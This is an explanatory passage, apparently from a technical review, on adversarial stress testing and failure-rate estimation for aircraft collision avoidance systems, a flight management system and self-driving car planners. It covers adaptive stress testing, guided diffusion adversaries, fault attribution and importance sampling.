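The 39 NMACs with TCAS are 39% more than the 28 with ACAS X, but several episodes could come from the same starting position and be nearly identical. NMACs occurred from 22 starting positions with TCAS and 10 with ACAS X. If the two systems were equally prone to these failures, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. The tests therefore favour ACAS X, but they are a poor measure of how much safer it is. Their main use was to show the developers which kinds of encounter had become worse.

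### Why none of these figures is a collision rate

The 18% is the share of starting positions from which a directed search found at least one NMAC. These positions were already dangerous, and the adversary chose the pilots' commands to make them worse. A position where one attempt in 2,000 ended in an NMAC counts the same as one where every attempt did. Positions where the search found none are not necessarily safe.

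MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured actual rates by running very large numbers of random encounters. Lee and colleagues quote these results for three sets of encounters:

| Set of encounters | Number simulated | NMACs with TCAS | NMACs with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory radar model | 6.0 million | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 5,700 |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 2,800 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 53 |

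The rate for ACAS X in the third set is about a hundred times the rate in the first, although the software is the same. These rates are per simulated encounter of a particular kind, so an analyst would also need to know how often aircraft get into such encounters to calculate NMACs per flight hour. The collision rate would be lower still, because an NMAC is a near miss.

The probability densities of the failures don't give a rate either. The altitude-crossing encounter has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density is a probability per unit of whatever the model measures, so its size depends on the units and doesn't by itself show how unlikely the encounter is. If each of 36 steps includes one turn rate, measuring it in radians instead of degrees multiplies the density by about 57 at every step, or by about 10⁶³ in total, although the flight is the same.

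Lee and colleagues use the density to compare how likely different encounters are. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, reject even this comparison, because a density describes one exact sequence of commands and ignores all the similar sequences that would also fail. A low-density encounter may belong to a much larger family of failures than a high-density one, so its type of failure could be more common in practice. Lipkis and Agogino also warn that readers can easily mistake these densities for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

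### What happened to the findings

The team reported its results to the ACAS X developers while the system was still changing. Apart from the coordination fault, most of the findings helped the developers understand the remaining risk. Lee and colleagues checked the 28 differential failures and judged them all to be rare in operation. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes the method as one of several tools that the Federal Aviation Administration uses to validate ACAS X. In September 2018, RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard for collision avoidance.

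### ACAS sXu and small drones

ACAS sXu is a version of ACAS X for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. It can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Since the aircraft are small, the tests defined failure more tightly, as two drones less than 50 feet apart horizontally and 15 feet vertically.

Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, replaced the tree search with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation. They report that this significantly improved the search, and they sorted the failures into broad categories. Random testing of such a system often needs an expert to set up dangerous situations. They avoided steering their tests towards suspected problems because independent testers are supposed to find problems that nobody expected.

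Lipkis and Agogino's 2023 slides describe the design in more detail. The adversary again chose the operators' commands for turn rate, vertical speed and forward acceleration. The drones could accelerate at no more than 0.5 g and began to follow an advisory after one second. With the trained adversary in control, 97% of episodes ended in a failure.

The 97% cannot be compared with the 18% for ACAS X, because the 97% is the share of episodes that failed after training and the 18% is a share of starting positions. The drones also moved differently, and their operators reacted faster. A high percentage shows that the adversary had learned to cause failures reliably, which helps developers who need many examples, but it does not measure how often failures would happen without an adversary. One plotted example, labelled a "freeze failure", does not count as a failure under the 50-foot rule, because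 the drones pass 183 feet apart.

Lipkis and Agogino wanted to give the ACAS sXu developers tools to continue stress testing the software themselves as it changed. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023) also applied the method to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart.

### A flight management system

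An airliner's flight management system turns a flight plan into a path that the autopilot can follow. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues worked with GE engineers to test the trajectory predictor of a commercial system still in development. The predictor takes the airports, a list of waypoints and the winds, and computes a path of straight lines and arcs.

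The length of an arc should equal its radius multiplied by the angle of the turn in radians. For example, an arc with a radius of 5 nautical miles that turns through 90 degrees should be about 7.9 nautical miles long. Moss and colleagues counted a failure when the predictor's arc length differed from the calculated length by more than 10 feet.

Every test was a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. At each step the tree search chose a random seed, which determined the direction and distance to the next waypoint and the wind there. An expert had set the usual distance at 50 nautical miles and the usual direction at due south, with wide variation around both. The predictor needs a complete flight plan, so the program ran the predictor only after choosing the last waypoint and then passed the score back up the tree.

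The waypoints therefore could not depend on anything the predictor did during the same test. The algorithm came from adaptive stress testing, but this was a fixed-parameter search with 48 settings, four for each waypoint. The tree filled in the settings one waypoint at a time.

Moss and colleagues compared it with three other methods. One drew waypoints at random. Another, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly adjusted the distribution from which it drew waypoints to resemble its most promising tests. The last sampled real routes from a navigational database, which the developers already used for testing. Each method had 5,000 runs of the predictor:

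| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | none |
| Random waypoints | 5 | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | run 61 |

The 4,394 failures represent fewer distinct faults, because the search kept refining failures it had already found. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, which is possible but unlikely under the random model. The routes sampled from the database produced no failures. Only adaptive stress testing found a more interesting group of failures, which involved waypoints that were close together but not identical.

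The score also steered the search towards large errors. Moss and colleagues defined the miss distance as

d = 100 · log(10 / error in feet)

which is negative when the error exceeds 10 feet. The reward was log p − d for a plan without a failure, and 100 times that amount for a plan with one. Suppose log p is −300, within the range of the failures they found, and the logarithm is natural. A plan with a harmless error of 1 foot scores −530. A plan with an error of 20 feet is a failure, but it scores about −23,000, because the factor of 100 also multiplies the penalty for being unlikely. Only an error of roughly 200 feet or more would score better than the harmless plan. A search with this reward is likely to pass over small errors, even though they count as failures.

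On the same assumption about the logarithm, the worst error it found corresponds to an arc length that was wrong by about 160 nautical miles. Random testing found one of about 130, so the gain was mostly in the number and likelihood of the failures, and much less in their severity.

Moss and colleagues gave the failures to the system's engineers to correct before deployment. They note that someone would still have to run each case through the complete flight management system to see whether it affects the flight, because the predictor's output passes through other software before it reaches the autopilot. They propose using the method during development, in addition to the tests that certification requires.

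### Work from 2025

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review from October 2025, cites the tests of ACAS X and the flight management system alongside work on formal proofs for collision avoidance. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) extended the approach to estimate how likely a failure is. They demonstrated it on two deliberately simple drone problems, one of which contains a realistic programming mistake.

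In that problem a drone has to hover at the centre of a square while random disturbances push it around. It can correct its position along only one axis at a time, so the controller corrects whichever displacement is larger, x or y. To avoid constant small movements, it should do nothing when the drone is very close to the centre, which a programmer could write as |x| + |y| < 0.05. The controller instead contains a sign error:

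| |x| − |y| | < 0.05

The controller still corrects a drone at x = 0.5 and y = 0, because the difference is 0.5. At x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 the difference is zero, so the controller does nothing even though the drone is far from the centre. This mistake creates narrow diagonal corridors where the drone can drift out of the square. An engineer who tested one axis at a time could easily miss these corridors.

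Random disturbances rarely keep a drone inside such a corridor long enough to cause a failure, and about 10 million random test runs produced none. The adversary, a neural network that received the drone's position but not the controller's code, learned to push the drone along the diagonals after about 10,000 training runs.

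## Step-by-step adversaries against self-driving cars, and the problem of unavoidable crashes

In the ACAS X tests, every aircraft carried the system under test and the simulated pilots obeyed it. A self-driving car has no such influence over the people around it, so an adversary that controls pedestrians or other drivers has much more freedom to cause a crash.

### The pedestrian crossing

The first car tested with adaptive stress testing (AST) drove at 25 mph towards a pedestrian crossing on an otherwise empty two-lane road. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the car's sensor errors, and could use either or both to cause a crash.

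The car used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model. It treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and braked to keep a safe distance, but it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew that this was unsafe and wanted to see whether AST could exploit it. They compared tree search over random seeds with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning:

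| Pedestrians | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Tree search: score without sensor errors | Network: simulator steps | Network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

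The score adds up the penalties for unlikely disturbances, so a score near zero means that nothing unusual happened before the crash. The network found the more likely crash in all three cases. Much of its advantage over tree search came from the sensor errors, which contributed little to these crashes. Tree search could not reduce these errors to zero, and many tiny errors added up to a large penalty. Without the sensor errors, the two scores for the first case are close.

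The network's advantage in simulator steps is less clear than the table suggests. Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but in the second case it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average number of steps in one tree search by 100, to represent the runs needed for confidence in the result, and describe no such multiplication for the network. A single tree search reached its first collision after about 4.9 million steps in the first case, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. By that count, the network needed a sixth as many steps in the first case and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. This count favours tree search somewhat, because it includes only the steps tree search took to reach its first collision, while the network's total includes the training that made its collisions more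 likely.

In the first case, both methods sent the pedestrian into the road and then towards the car. Tree search made the pedestrian almost stop and then turn sharply into the car's path, while the network produced a smoother curve. With two pedestrians, one walked into the car in a similar way, and the other affected only how the car drove. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both crashes, so they had no reason to change the car.

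In the second case, by contrast, the pedestrian walked almost straight ahead at a steady speed, and the car hit them because it had ignored them until they stepped into the road. The remedy is to make the car monitor people beyond the kerb.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An adversary that controls other road users can make any car crash, for instance by sending a pedestrian into the side of a stationary car. Even a perfect driver couldn't avoid such crashes, so the adversary's success rate doesn't by itself measure how safe the car is.

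Simulated crashes can be misleading even without an adversary. *AETHER* (2026) describes tests of four planners, the programs that choose a car's path, among vehicles that repeated recorded movements. Between 39 and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, usually because a replayed vehicle hit the planner's car from behind after that car had left its own recorded path. About 63% of the collisions in replayed traffic were not the planner's fault. When the other vehicles could react, these fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes, while at-fault collisions went from 113 to 139, which was not a significant change.

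Researchers have tried to solve this problem by penalising unlikely behaviour, counting only crashes the car could have avoided, making the adversary follow traffic rules, and basing the adversary's behaviour on recorded human driving.

### Penalising unlikely behaviour

AST's reward already contains a penalty for unlikely disturbances. At the crossing, this helped when the car had a fault that an ordinary pedestrian could expose. But the penalty only ranks crashes, so the search still returns the most likely one it finds, however unlikely that is. If a car handles all ordinary behaviour, the most likely remaining crash may be one that nobody could avoid. Unavoidable crashes are therefore likely to make up a larger share of the results as the car improves.

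In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used AST to find 25 failures in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. This happened partly because any approach within half a metre of a car counted as a failure, even if the car was stationary.

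The penalty also depends on the pedestrian model. Real pedestrians usually try not to walk into a car, but the model used at the crossing did not account for the car's position, so it overestimates how likely such crashes are.

### Counting only crashes that the car could have avoided

Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that it depended on fault. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules under which no collision occurs if everyone complies. RSS defines a safe distance between two road users. For a car following another, with no reaction delay, it is

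d = v₁² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, b is how hard the car behind must brake if necessary, and B is the hardest the car in front can brake. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. The car behaves improperly if it doesn't then respond as the rules require.

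In these tests b was 0.7 g, so a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 11.1 m/s had a safe distance of 9 metres. Halving b would double that distance to 18 metres. A car that began braking 12 metres away would therefore be blameless with b at 0.7 g but at fault with b at 0.35 g. Corso and colleagues warn that testers should choose these numbers carefully because they affect which failures the search finds.

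Under the new reward, a crash counted as a failure only if the share of time steps with improper driving exceeded a threshold. In episodes without such a crash, this share guided the search in place of the distance to the pedestrian. The published formula gives this share a minus sign, which would discourage improper driving, although the stated aim is to encourage it.

The team drew 1,000 episodes from an adversary trained with each reward. With the ordinary reward, the most common crashes were not the car's fault. With the new reward, every crash involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the episode.

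In a typical crash under the ordinary reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. Under the new reward, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian directly in front of it, and Corso and colleagues consider the car clearly at fault. However, the adversary caused this failure by choosing the sensor errors. If errors that large almost never occur, the crash is no more useful than one caused by a pedestrian who runs at the car. An adversary that controls the sensors can make a good driving program look careless, so a fault rule still needs a realistic limit on sensor errors.

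In a separate experiment, the search earned a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found, with no reward based on fault. Pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 failures. The other 10 pointed to possible faults in the cars, compared with none before. In 4 of these the leading car braked too little, and in 6 the second car followed too closely. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

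RSS asks whether the car followed a particular set of rules. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, instead ask whether any driver could still escape. They train a neural network to estimate

V(s) = min over driving policies of (max over time of h)

where h is −1 while the vehicles are a safe distance apart and a large positive number otherwise. A negative V means that the best possible driving would avoid a collision from situation s. At each step, the adversary considers the 20 moves that a model of human driving rates most likely. It picks the one that brings it closest to the car, but avoids moves that make V positive if it can.

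The team tested this in Waymax, a simulator that recreates recorded traffic, on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data. Against a car that repeated its recorded path, removing the escape condition raised the collision rate from 76.1% to 82.7%. When Diffusion Planner, a learned driving program, controlled the car instead, it avoided a collision in 86.5% of the scenes with the condition and 52.7% without it.

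These results suggest, but don't prove, that the condition removes many situations where a crash is unavoidable. When Diffusion Planner crashes, either the crash was unavoidable or the planner made a mistake, which is what a tester is looking for. The 86.5% could also mean that the tests became easier. Cui and colleagues conclude that most crashes from a rival method, ADV-BMT, were theoretically unavoidable because the planner survived only 32.4% of that method's scenes. But the 32.4% shows only that this one planner didn't avoid the crashes. Diffusion Planner also drove the car in some of the data used to train the network, so it is not a fully independent check.

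### Adversaries that follow rules

Another approach restricts the adversary with driving rules. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019), each adversary has a ranked list of these rules, and its reward depends both on them and on the requirement for the car under test. In one test, the adversary is in front of the car as both approach a yellow traffic light.

*A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* (2020) describes adversary vehicles that respond to the car under test without breaking traffic rules or the usual conventions about fault. On a straight multi-lane road, both cars with a conservative driving policy and cars willing to take extreme evasive action typically avoided collisions. This is good evidence for the method, because a useful test should separate cautious drivers from aggressive ones, but an unrestricted adversary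 could hit both.

The restrictions may weaken the adversary very little. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) discards movements that break road or signal rules or exceed a vehicle's physical limits. In the MetaDrive simulator, the attack succeeded in 92.6% of scenes without these limits and 92.4% with them. But the car under attack was repeating a recorded path and could not react. Against three controllers that could react, analyzing failed attacks and trying again raised the success rate by 7.2 to 14 percentage points.

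Making the other vehicles follow traffic rules doesn't guarantee that a crash is avoidable either. In *KG-ASG*, one vehicle causes the collision while up to two others may reduce the self-driving car's room to escape. Each could drive legally, and the car could still have no way to avoid the crash.

### Traffic models learned from human driving

A list of rules also permits strange behaviour, such as repeated legal lane changes for no reason. Many recent adversaries therefore use a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded movements, and a neural network learns to recover the originals. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new movement that resembles the recordings by removing the noise in many small steps.

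To make this movement dangerous, testers add guidance. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* gives the target as

p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(−βE(x))

Here x is a movement and q(x) is its probability under the traffic model. The energy E(x) is low when the movement is dangerous, and β sets how much danger counts. The logarithm of the right-hand side is log q(x) − βE(x), which balances likelihood against danger much as the AST reward does. But AST looks for the single best episode, while guided diffusion draws samples, and it usually only approximates this target. In a closed-loop test, the adversary's movement comes about as follows:

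1. The network receives the map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles, and starts from a random path for the adversary.
2. It estimates what the path would look like without noise.
3. The program computes the energy of this estimate and works out which small change to each position would lower it most.
4. It shifts the path in that direction, and the network removes a little more noise. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no noise is left.
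5. The simulator moves the adversary along the first part of the path. The car under test responds, and the process starts again from the new situation.

That study used 20 denoising steps and applied the guidance only in the later ones, when little noise remained. For crossings, its energy term was

E = −Σ exp(−t² / 2λₜ − d² / 2λ_d)

The sum runs over the points on the adversary's path. At each point, t is the time until the two vehicles would be closest if they kept their current velocities, d is the distance between them at that moment, and the two λ values set how quickly the term shrinks toward zero. With both λ values set to 2, a point with t = 1 second and d = 1 metre contributes −0.61, while a point with t = 4 seconds and d = 1 metre contributes −0.01.

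Guiding the adversary towards the car's current position often led to abrupt or unavoidable crashes, so the team aimed the adversary at a place the car would reach slightly later. With a lead of one second, for example, the adversary tries to get there a second before the car, which gives the car some time to brake.

The reported collision rates come from a different manoeuvre, in which the adversary cuts in and brakes. The guidance for this manoeuvre had no collision term and only moved the adversary into the car's lane and slowed it down. The team tested two planners in 25 scenes picked by hand from the nuPlan data. At-fault collisions rose from 4% to 23% for Diffusion Planner and from 4% to 26% for the team's own planner. The gap between 23% and 26% is less than one scene. The overall driving score fell from 80 to 67 for Diffusion Planner and from 85 to 54 for the team's planner, which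 had been better in ordinary traffic. Neither planner tried to steer around the adversary in the cut-in and braking tests.

This kind of guidance makes a collision more likely but doesn't require one. In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) choose a type of collision, such as rear-end or head-on, and correct the path at every generation step so that it would produce the right point of contact, angle and severity. They use flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into a movement along a smooth curve. In tests with three planners in the TBSim simulator, collisions occurred in up to 46.4% of scenes from the nuScenes dataset and up to 83.1% from nuPlan. The rates stay below 100% because the correction assumes the car will follow its current plan, but the car can still replan and brake.

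*RiskFlow* (2026) criticises guided diffusion because its many steps take time and let errors build up, and proposes generating the whole movement in one step. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) report figures that support this criticism in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*. With guidance, increasing the denoising steps from 5 to 25 raised the time for each new plan from 129 to 526 milliseconds and made the traffic less realistic, raising the error from 0.51 to 0.69.

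### Realism against attack success

Both Phoolari and colleagues and Cui and colleagues varied how far the adversary could depart from normal driving, and measured collisions and realism in Waymax:

| Study | Setting | Collision rate | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoolari and colleagues | weak guidance | 18.9% | 0.53 |
| | medium guidance | 33.6% | 0.58 |
| | strong guidance | 47.8% | 0.66 |
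| Cui and colleagues | 10 most likely moves | 20.3% | 0.153 |
| | 20 most likely moves | 76.1% | 0.161 |
| | 50 most likely moves | 79.4% | 0.495 |
| | 100 most likely moves | 80.5% | 0.517 |

The two studies measure realism error on different scales. In the first study, realism got steadily worse as collisions increased. Strong guidance also raised the average impact speed from 4.2 to 7.8 m/s and the share of adversaries that left the road from 2.8% to 5.8%. In the second, going from 10 to 20 moves produced nearly four times as many collisions with almost no loss of realism, while going from 20 to 50 raised the collision rate by only 3 percentage points and tripled the realism error. A tester can therefore gain a lot from a small departure from normal driving but little more from a larger one, at least against a car that repeats its recorded path.

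These measures capture only part of what makes driving realistic. Phoolari and colleagues compare how often each level of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) occurs in simulated and recorded traffic, so emergency braking on an empty motorway counts the same as emergency braking for a child. The measures also average over all vehicles, so one strange adversary among dozens of normal cars has little effect. Ordinary traffic driven by the Intelligent Driver Model had an error of 0.80, worse than that of the strongest attack. A low error therefore shows that the traffic moves smoothly, but not that a real driver would behave like the adversary.

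### Who is at fault in a generated crash

Common definitions of fault conflict even for simple crashes. Under the rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which follow those of nuPlan, a car is usually not at fault when another vehicle hits it from behind, but it is at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. In the crossing tests by Corso and colleagues, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. RSS classified the car's behaviour as proper, but the car would be at fault under the nuPlan-style rules.

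Simple tests of avoidability can also mislead. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use language models to script traffic. They call a crash avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before it, the car had 5 metres of free space beside it or enough clear road ahead to stop. By this test, 39.8% of crashes were avoidable with one speed policy for the car and 80.3% with another. But the test also counts a crash as avoidable when another vehicle hits the car from behind on an otherwise empty road, because the car had room to stop. Ghazal and colleagues themselves call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault.

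A stricter method replays the crash with a different driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the adversary's path fixed and replace the car under test with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute it to the car. They used three models of such a driver: a fuzzy-logic model linked to the regulation, a Japanese industry model, and RSS. The table shows the share of crashes that each model avoided, and how often the adversary's motion exceeded physical limits:

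| Source of the crashes | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS | Time steps beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Geometric interception | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS, the team's own method | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

STRIVE uses a traffic model learned from human driving, and SafeSim uses guided diffusion. Human driving data alone evidently don't ensure that a crash is avoidable. CARS also starts from a diffusion model, but then trains it by reinforcement learning and switches adversaries if another vehicle becomes the greater threat. The reward Xiao and colleagues list encourages a sustained approach and a collision, but has no term for fault. CARS's high scores may therefore come from the gradual approach, which gives a careful driver time to brake.

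The three reference drivers agree less than the overall figures suggest. All three avoided the crash in 73.8% of the CARS cases, and none did in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on which model the tester chooses. The models also brake but never steer. In roundabouts, where steering matters more, the fuzzy model avoided 57.5% of the crashes, and steering might have prevented some of the rest.

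Because the adversary's path is fixed in the replay, it does not react when the careful driver brakes early, and may pass harmlessly in front. An adversary that reacts at every step could adjust and hit the careful driver too. The replay therefore shows that a better driver would have avoided that particular movement, but not that it would have escaped the same adversary if it could react. Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles, and note that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own models of movement and rules of responsibility.

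## Estimating how often a controller fails

A directed search chooses dangerous conditions, so the share of its runs that fail, such as the 97% for ACAS sXu, is not a failure rate. To get a failure rate, the tester has to know how much more often the search sampled each condition than it really occurs, and correct for the difference. Importance sampling makes this correction.

### Importance sampling

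Suppose fog occurs 1% of the time, and a car fails in 10% of foggy runs and never in clear weather. Its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 runs with natural weather, a tester would expect 10 foggy runs and one failure, but would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

If the tester simulates fog in half of 1,000 runs, about 50 of the 500 foggy runs fail. Dividing 50 by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 5%, which is 50 times too high because fog occurs just 1% of the time. To correct for this, each foggy run should count as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a run. The 50 failures then count as one, and the estimate is 1 / 1,000 = 0.1%, the correct rate.

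Both methods give the right answer on average, but the estimate with extra fog is much more precise. After 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.001 with natural weather, as large as the failure rate itself, and about 0.00014 with extra fog. Matching that precision with natural weather would take about 53,000 runs.

The same argument works for any disturbances. As before, p(x) is the natural probability of x. Let q(x) be the probability with which the tester samples it, and c(x) the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

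P(failure) = Σ p(x) · c(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · c(x)

The last expression is an average over disturbances drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it from n runs:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · c(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The ratio w is the importance weight. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives some probability to every failure that can occur. If the same disturbances always lead to the same outcome, the ideal q samples only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every weight then equals the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires already knowing all the failures and the failure rate, so practical methods try to approximate it.

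### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues used a neural network to pick difficult tracks, which cut the median number of episodes needed to find a driving failure from 1,000 to 5. The network can also supply the sampling distribution for estimating the failure rate. Twelve numbers, all fixed before the run, describe the shape of each track.

The predictor learned from weaker versions of the agents because the finished ones fail too rarely. The simulated humanoid, for example, would fall only about three times in 300,000 episodes. The predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the agent's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions.

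It might seem best to sample each track in proportion to its predicted failure probability, f(x). Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root is better when the outcome is partly random. A failure on track x adds p(x) / q(x) to the total, and the variance of the estimate depends on the average square of what each run adds:

Σ q(x) · f(x) · [p(x) / q(x)]² = Σ p(x)² · f(x) / q(x)

This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x).

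In one example, two tracks are equally common, and the agent fails 64% of the time on track A and 1% of the time on track B. Sampling in proportion to f gives 64 runs on A for every run on B. A rare failure on B then has a weight of 32.5 and shifts the estimate a lot, and the variance is the same as if each track were chosen with equal probability. Sampling in proportion to the square root of f, which is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, gives 8 runs on A for every run on B. This reduces the weight of a failure on B to 4.5 and cuts the variance by more than half.

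To sample this way, the program draws a track at random and keeps it with probability √f(x). It keeps 20% of the tracks with a predicted failure probability of 0.04, and 1% of those with 0.0001. Predicting a track's failure probability with the network takes very little computation compared with running the agent on it.

Uesato and colleagues called an estimate reliable if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For driving, a reliable estimate took 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. The team checked the estimates against true rates it had measured separately with millions of random runs.

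The savings are factors of about 14 and 34, far below the factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding a single failure. A search for one failure can concentrate on the few worst tracks, but an estimate of the failure rate also has to include the milder ones, because together they may cause many of the failures.

Even a rough estimate can help engineers choose between versions of a controller. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so those 36 could not be ranked. Testing with the predictor quickly found the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as robust as the one from random testing. Robustness did not improve steadily during training, so simply choosing the last version would have been a poor method.

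If every prediction is ten times too high, the sampling distribution stays the same, because only the relative sizes matter. The estimated failure rate becomes unreliable when the predictor underestimates the chance of failure in particular conditions. If it gives a track a failure probability of 0.0001 when the true value is 0.25, the program keeps that track 1% of the time instead of 50%. Most tests of moderate length then miss the track's failures and give a rate that is too low, while an occasional test finds one and gives a rate that is far too high.

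This could happen if the finished agent fails in ways its weaker versions did not. A simpler method in the same study had this problem with one of the five humanoids. It replayed starting conditions that had caused failures in training, and none of them caused a failure any more, although the agent could still fall. Uesato and colleagues reduced the risk by making the humanoid's predictor give higher failure probabilities for unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running random testing alongside and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

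### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

If each run takes a lot of computation, a tester can fit a surrogate model to a few hundred runs and calculate the failure rate from it. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. A run counted as a failure if the network missed a runway that was in view.

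The search varied two settings, the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and the flight simulator X-Plane produced an image for each pair. The model of normal operation centred the angle on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 and made short distances more likely than long ones.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process that predicts the probability of failure at every angle and distance. In each round, the algorithm picks three new tests:

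- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate the boundary more exactly
- one drawn from the predicted failure region according to how often those conditions occur

The first two rules also favour likely conditions at the start, but less so as the test goes on. After 333 rounds, the algorithm had run the detector 999 times and found 571 failures. It then divided the whole range into a 500 by 500 grid of points and added up the natural probabilities of the points where the surrogate predicted failure. This gave a failure probability of 0.0058, so random testing would have found about 6 failures in 999 runs. The estimate had settled after just over 400 runs.

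Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. The method's error was below 1% on all three after 999 runs. The estimate of 0.0058 depends on the assumed spread of approach angles, as Moss and colleagues emphasise, and it applies to a single image. A landing involves many similar images in a row, so the chance that the detector fails at least once could be quite different.

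The grid works because there are only two settings. With five settings and the same spacing, it would have about 30 trillion points. Moss and colleagues report that engineers were using the method to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

### Weights that multiply at every step

A step-wise adversary can also sample dangerous disturbances more often, as long as it records the probability of each choice. The weight of an episode is then a product with one factor for each step:

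w = [p(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] · [p(x₂ | s₂) / q(x₂ | s₂)] · …

The randomness that the adversary doesn't control has the same probability in both models, so it cancels out. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the controller or the rest of the simulator works.

Small changes at each step accumulate, so a few unusual episodes can determine the whole estimate. Suppose the natural gust at each step follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary raises the mean to 0.5. After 100 steps, a typical episode has a weight of about 4 in a million, although the average weight is still exactly 1. An episode whose logarithmic weight is one standard deviation higher counts 148 times as much as the typical one.

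In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) deal with this by training the adversary to disturb the system only as much as each situation requires. Their neural network works like the one by Koren and colleagues that takes the simulator's state as input, but it also sets a separate spread of disturbances for each state.

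During training, the program keeps a collection of episodes that should come to resemble the real mixture of failures. It gives each episode a score:

score = natural probability × closeness to failure / probability under the current network

A new episode replaces an old one with probability min(1, new score / old score). The program then adjusts the network to make the disturbances in the collection more likely. The score uses a gradual measure of closeness to failure, so safe episodes don't all score zero.

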